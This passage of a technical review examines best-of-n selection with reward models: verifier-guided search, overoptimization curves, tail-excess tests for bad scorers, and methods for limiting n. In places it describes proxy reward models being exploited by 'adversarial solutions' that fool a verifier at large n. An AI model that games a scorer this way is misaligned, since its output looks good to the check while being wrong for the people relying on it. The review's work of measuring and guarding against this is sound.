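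Buvanesh and colleagues then used group scoring in a search. Every 2,048 tokens, up to four times, the system scored the partial solutions in random groups of four and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter. With 128 initial solutions, scoring each partial solution three times instead of once raised final accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points across three datasets and two models, so fresh error had affected which partial solutions survived. On programming problems, the search beat the better of two rival methods by 10 points. Part of that lead may come from how the final answer was chosen, because each rival used its own method for that step.

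### Using scores less strictly

Beam search always keeps the highest scores, even when the differences between candidates are tiny. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, use scores as probabilities instead. Their method generates one possible next step at a time and accepts it with probability

(V·Q)^α

where V is a process reward model's score for the step, Q is a separate model's estimate of the chance of eventual success, and α controls how strongly the scores affect the choice. If the method rejects five proposals in a row, it draws one of them at random, favoring those with higher scores. It builds five solutions independently in this way and returns their most common final answer.

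The table shows accuracy with a small Qwen generator. The process reward model's training data came from the MATH benchmark's training problems, so the science questions in ScienceQA were less similar to that data.

| Method | MATH | ScienceQA | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 70.6% | 56.0% | 47.9% |
| 25 answers, votes weighted by score | 80.5% | 67.0% | 59.4% |
| Beam search on V, top path | 77.4% | 44.8% | 46.0% |
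| Beam search on V, majority vote | 78.4% | 62.1% | 57.0% |
| Beam search on Q, top path | 80.1% | 64.8% | 58.7% |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency, α = 10 | 81.1% | 70.3% | 63.1% |

On ScienceQA, beam search guided by step scores did worse than a single answer when it returned the top path, but better when the surviving paths voted. Much of the loss in accuracy therefore came from how the final answer was chosen, not from which paths the search kept. Guiding the search with estimates of eventual success also worked much better than using step scores alone. Longer outputs don't explain the new method's lead over the weighted vote, because both generated about 15,000 tokens per question.

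Fadeeva and colleagues also varied the search budget on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. Beam search guided by step scores remained competitive on MATH as the number of paths and continuations grew from one to eight. It started to worsen at about three of each on ScienceQA and about five of each on a set of olympiad problems.

In another test on the same questions, they added Gaussian noise to the verifiers' log-odds and converted the results back to probabilities. Accuracy generally fell as the noise grew, but the beam searches lost more than their method did, especially on ScienceQA. This may be because their method's independent acceptance decisions and final vote reduce the effect of a single inflated score. The added noise is unrelated to an answer's content, so the test measures how well each method tolerates random error, but not how well it would resist a scorer that consistently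 prefers the same kind of wrong step.

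## Do real scorers get worse with more samples, and can one tell in advance?

Some real scorers choose worse answers as the number of candidates grows, but most scorers in recent tests did not clearly do so within the range tested. A developer can check a scorer in advance by grading a sample of answers, but the check is reliable only up to the number of answers sampled for each prompt.

### The first downturns

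In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues reported that performance declined beyond 400 candidates, using a generator and a verifier with 6 billion parameters each. They suggest that a large enough search finds "adversarial solutions" that fool the verifier. The same generator wrote the training and test solutions, so a change of generator can't explain the decline.

They also let several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 candidates, and among about the top 30 of 3,200. With voting, a single overrated solution can lose to slightly lower-ranked solutions that agree with each other. Voting doesn't help if most of the top solutions make the same mistake.

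Gao and colleagues measured downturns in more detail in 2022, using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. The gold model compared pairs of answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter generator. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, then selected answers by proxy score and graded them by gold score. The training labels always favored the answer with the higher gold score, so random labeling mistakes can't explain the downturns.

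As n grew, the average gold score of the selected answers rose and then fell. The gain over a single answer closely followed

gain = d·(α − β·d), where d = √KL

with α and β fitted for each proxy. If score and quality were jointly normal, the gain would be roughly proportional to d, because both grow like √(ln n), and β would be close to zero. A positive β makes the gain peak at d = α/(2β) and return to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For a proxy that does best at n = 100, the fitted curve reaches zero only at about 5 million candidates.

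Larger proxies had smaller values of β. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. They chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold scores well when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. The table shows the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

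| Candidates (n) | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score rises, falls and rises again. The gold model also rates the pothole above the traditional answer, the sponge, so its scores contain errors too. Gold scores in later experiments of this design, such as those of Aouad and colleagues, may also contain errors.

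### Tests on 65 pairings of scorer and task

Gui and colleagues avoided this problem by using tasks whose answers a program can check. They took the answers and scores from a benchmark that Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) released with *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. The benchmark covers competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro), programming (MBPP+) and instruction following (IFEval). Each task has about 500 prompts with 32 answers each, and the answers come from Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Thirteen reward models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored the answers, which gives 65 pairings of reward model and task.

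For each pairing, the researchers calculated the tail excess, which is the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers to each prompt minus the accuracy of all 32. It was negative in six pairings, all on MBPP+. Ranking accuracy in the table is how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one when the two are compared.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Tail excess (percentage points) | Best n | Loss from best n to n = 32 (percentage points) |
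|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus rose and then fell by a statistically clear amount. The three models mentioned earlier that did worse than random choice are Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters, so a large reward model can fail this way too.

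Gui and colleagues also tested a deliberately crude scorer based on verbosity. It had a negative tail excess on all five tasks, so the method can detect bad scorers outside programming. None of the 13 trained reward models had a negative tail excess on the four non-programming tasks.

The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus had a tail excess of +13.0 percentage points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. Accuracy fell from its peak to n = 32 by 1.1 points for Llama's programs and 17.8 points for Haiku's. Eurus's overall results may therefore rise and then fall partly because they average a generator for which selection works with one for which it fails. The tail excess of the other five reward models in the table also changed sign between generators.

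### Tests with 256 answers per problem

A pool of 32 answers can't show a downturn that starts after the 32nd, so Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 MATH-500 problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems. Three Skywork reward models and a fourth, Tulu-3 8B, scored every answer twice, with and without the question.

This gave 16 accuracy curves. Three were highest at 256 candidates, and only one had a statistically clear downturn. The other 12 peaked earlier, but their later losses were at most 1.1 percentage points and could be due to chance. When the reward models saw the questions, as they normally would, none of the eight curves had a clear downturn.

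The exception was Tulu on MATH-500 without the questions. To find out why, the researchers added two controls that kept the usual chat format, one with a placeholder instead of the question and one with a question from a different problem.

| What Tulu saw | Ranking accuracy | Excess accuracy of the top 1% (percentage points) | Best n | Loss from best n to n = 256 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
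| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 |
| Answer alone | 58.1% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Placeholder and answer | 69.8% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 |
| Wrong question and answer | 61.3% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 |

The placeholder test withheld the question too, but its small loss was not statistically clear, which suggests that the missing question did not cause the downturn in the answer-alone test. The answer-alone test also changed the format by presenting the answer as a user message instead of an assistant reply, which may have caused much of the failure.

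The answers Tulu ranked in the top 1% in this test were shorter than the rest, so it was not simply rewarding length. They were also 2.6 percentage points less likely to have a boxed final answer. The grading program looks for a boxed answer, so part of the loss may reflect missing boxes rather than faulty mathematics.

Some other scorers do get worse on mathematics problems with more samples, as in the GSM8K tests of Yu and colleagues. So the subject of the problems doesn't by itself determine whether more samples are safe.

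### How to test a scorer

Gui and colleagues' method needs K graded answers to each of many prompts, preferably from the generator that the system will use. The developer ranks the answers to each prompt by score, from 1 for the lowest to K for the highest. Tied answers each get the average correctness of their tied group. The developer then averages correctness at each rank across prompts to estimate the calibration curve.

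Let c_j be the average correctness at rank j, and let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a. The accuracy of best-of-n on this pool is exactly

accuracy(n) = Σ [C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n)] · c_j, summed over j from n to K

The fraction is the probability that the best of n answers drawn without replacement has rank j. This happens when the draw includes the answer at rank j and takes the other n − 1 from the j − 1 answers ranked below it. The formula averages over every possible draw, so no simulation is needed.

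For example, suppose K = 4 and the average correctness, from lowest rank to highest, is 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6.

| Candidates (n) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.60 |

Accuracy falls at n = 4 because the top-ranked answers are right less often than those just below them. The tail excess of the top quarter is still positive, at 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1. Tail excess is negative only when the top answers are worse than a random one, so it can miss a smaller decline like this one, and a developer should look at the whole accuracy curve.

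Choosing the best n and measuring its accuracy on the same prompts is also risky, because the highest measured accuracy tends to be partly due to luck. This is the winner's curse again, applied to the choice of n. Choosing n on half of the prompts and measuring its accuracy on the other half avoids the problem.

### Does limiting n help?

Gui and colleagues applied this procedure to the 65 pairings, using each half of the prompts once to choose n and once to test it. If the tail excess was negative on the half used for choosing, they limited n to the value between 1 and 32 that worked best on that half. Otherwise they kept n = 32.

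On the six pairings with a negative tail excess, the limit raised accuracy on the test halves by an average of 9.2 percentage points. The gain equaled the loss in the table for every reward model except Skywork-Llama, where it was 3.9 points, slightly less than the loss. Four of the six gains remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Over all 65 pairings, the average gain was 0.85 points, and essentially all of it came from these six.

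The researchers also tested how well different measurements predict where a limit on n will help. Each of the 65 pairings has two halves, which gives 130 cases. A limit clearly helped on the test half in nine of them, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA. The researchers summarized each predictor by its AUC, the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a case where a limit helped than to one where it did not.

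| Predictor | Needs graded answers? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | Yes | 0.983 |
| Ranking accuracy | Yes | 0.972 |
| Spread of the top scores | No | 0.355 |

The difference between the first two is not statistically significant (95% interval −0.003 to 0.042), but with only nine positive cases, the test could easily miss a real difference. Ranking accuracy is a reasonable first check, and the accuracy curve shows where to set the limit.

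The poor result for the spread of the top scores reflects the weakness of label-free methods described earlier.

The exact width of the tail mattered little. Using the top two or top eight answers instead of the top four gave AUCs of 0.972 and 0.976. But with the top eight, the tail excess for Eurus became slightly positive, so including more answers can hide a problem near the very top.

### Tuning softer selection rules

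Khalaf and colleagues propose another way to use graded answers, called HedgeTune. It converts scores to ranks and looks for the setting at which slightly stronger selection would no longer change average quality. For best-of-n, it treats n as continuous and solves

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The left-hand side is the derivative of the best-of-n integral with respect to n. Increasing n moves weight from ranks below e^(−1/n) to ranks above it. At n = 10, the dividing rank is about 0.90. At the best n, the quality gained above the dividing rank equals the quality lost below it.

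HedgeTune can also set the temperature in soft best-of-n. At the best setting, quality and score rank have zero covariance among the answers that the rule returns. If the covariance is positive, weighting the scores more would raise quality, and if it is negative, weighting them less would. The method also works for "best-of-Poisson", where the number of candidates is 1 plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. With a suitable mean for that draw, the output is almost the same as that of ideal exponential reweighting by score rank.

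In an artificial test, Khalaf and colleagues made true quality equal to the score except in the top ranks, where quality fell as the score rose. With this flaw in the top 5% of 60,000 answers, soft selection at the best temperature gave about 10% higher quality than best-of-n once there were around 50 or more candidates. In a more realistic test, they trained small proxy reward models on the preferences of a gold model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels corrupted. They used a pool of 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In the cases where best-of-n got worse with more samples, soft selection with a tuned temperature stayed near the peak.

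HedgeTune relies on a theorem that average quality has at most one turning point as selection strengthens, whatever the true reward. The theorem as stated is too broad for best-of-n, where Gui and colleagues prove only that the accuracy curve has no more turning points than the calibration curve, which can have several. Suppose accuracy is 0.2 in the lower half of ranks, 0.8 from there to the 97th percentile, 0.2 up to the 99.95th percentile and 1 above it. Best-of-n accuracy is then 0.70 at n = 5, 0.27 at n = 100 and 0.99 at n = 10,000. A method that stops at the first solution of the equation could return a poor n. For best-of-n, a developer can avoid this by computing accuracy at every n up to the size of the pool.

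Gui and colleagues found that a simpler form of soft selection did about as well as a limit on n. They kept all 32 candidates, converted scores to ranks and chose the temperature on half of the prompts. Both methods raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on the six pairings with a negative tail excess. The limit takes less compute because it avoids generating most of the candidates.

Both approaches need a measure of true quality. When no direct check is available, Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model or a reward model that takes more compute to run. The tuning then fits selection to that model's scores, including any errors it shares with the scorer.

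### What a finite pool can't show

A pool with K answers per prompt gives no guarantee about n above K, because a flaw in the top fraction δ of ranks has little effect until n approaches 1/δ. If the top 0.1% of answers are bad, the flaw can change accuracy by at most 3 percentage points at n = 32 and 23 points at n = 256.

Gui and colleagues prove that results up to n = K can't rule out such a flaw, as Dorner and colleagues proved for right-or-wrong answers. They therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

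Adding prompts reduces random error but doesn't solve this problem. With 500 prompts and 32 answers each, about 16 of the 16,000 answers belong to the top 0.1% for their prompts. Ranking the answers within each prompt doesn't identify those 16, because the highest of 32 answers is on average only at the 97th percentile. Comparing scores across prompts might identify them, but many reward models add a different offset for each prompt, which makes the scores not comparable.

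Larger pools solve the problem, and a developer doesn't have to grade every answer in them. Suppose a pool has 1,000 answers per prompt. Best-of-100 selects one of the 50 highest-scoring answers more than 99% of the time. The developer still has to generate and score all 1,000 answers, but grading only those 50 is enough to estimate accuracy from n = 100 to n = 1,000.

Estimates near the end of the curve are also the least precise. At n = K, the estimate uses only the top-scoring answer to each prompt. With 500 prompts and accuracy near 50%, its standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so small declines are hard to distinguish from chance.

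Extrapolation can still work, as it did for Gao and colleagues from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000. It worked only because the curve kept the same form over that range, which a developer can't verify from a smaller pool.

### Which noise models fit the results?

Errors that are independent of quality can't explain the clearest failures. As explained earlier, such errors never make the top-ranked answers less accurate than average, so they could produce a negative tail excess only by chance. The tail excesses for Starling on MBPP+ and for Tulu on MATH-500 without the questions are too negative to be due to chance, so heavy tails alone can't account for them.

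Ranking accuracy helps narrow the choice among noise models with dependent errors. Starling's was below 50%, which suggests a systematic preference for some wrong programs. Tulu ranked answers better than chance overall but put too many wrong ones at the very top. Either noisier scores for wrong answers or a systematic preference for a few unusual answers could produce that pattern. The change of sign between generators is another reason not to describe a reward model by one fixed noise distribution.

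Curves that rise and then fall but stay above the average of a random draw are harder to interpret, because heavy-tailed independent errors, noisier scores for bad answers and a wrong target can all produce this shape. Fitting the formula of Gao and colleagues to the average curve doesn't distinguish between these causes.

The mostly flat curves on math problems could come from exponential error tails, which lead to a plateau, or from errors shared by all solutions that reach the same final answer. They could also come from Gaussian errors if the remaining gains are too small to measure.

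A rising curve also doesn't show how quality will behave with more samples. In the simulations described earlier, average quality was still rising at 512 candidates under both Gaussian errors and Student-t errors with 30 degrees of freedom, although the two have very different limits. A developer would need a much larger pool to distinguish them, or direct evidence about the tail, such as the scores of many wrong answers to the same prompt. Gui and colleagues could not estimate the tail's shape on the benchmark because it had only 32 answers per prompt.
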